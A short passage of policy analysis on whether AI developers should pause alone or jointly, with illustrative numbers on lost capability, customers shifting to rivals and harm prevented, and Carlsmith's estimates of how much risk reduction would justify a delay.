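A company acting alone would lose 20 to prevent 8 units of harm, so its capability loss outweighs the benefit of pausing even if it cares about harm to everybody. Its rivals would gain 15 of that 20, however, so the loss to society would be only 5. If all four companies pause, no customers move between them, and they give up 20 in total to prevent 100 units of harm. The joint pause stops being worthwhile only if companies outside the agreement would recreate more than 80 of those 100 units.

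A company that weighs the harm to everyone against its own losses should pause first if there is more than about an 11% chance that the other three will follow. Even if the chance is lower, pausing alone would make sense if its rivals were too far behind to take its customers, or if most of the harm came from its own model.

A joint delay may be justified even if it reduces risk only slightly. Carlsmith assumes that safe superintelligence would prevent all ordinary deaths, which amount to about 0.75% of people a year, and remove a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes. He estimates that another year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much future generations count. At the same rate, a six-week delay by every developer would need to reduce the risk by only 0.01 to 0.12 percentage points.
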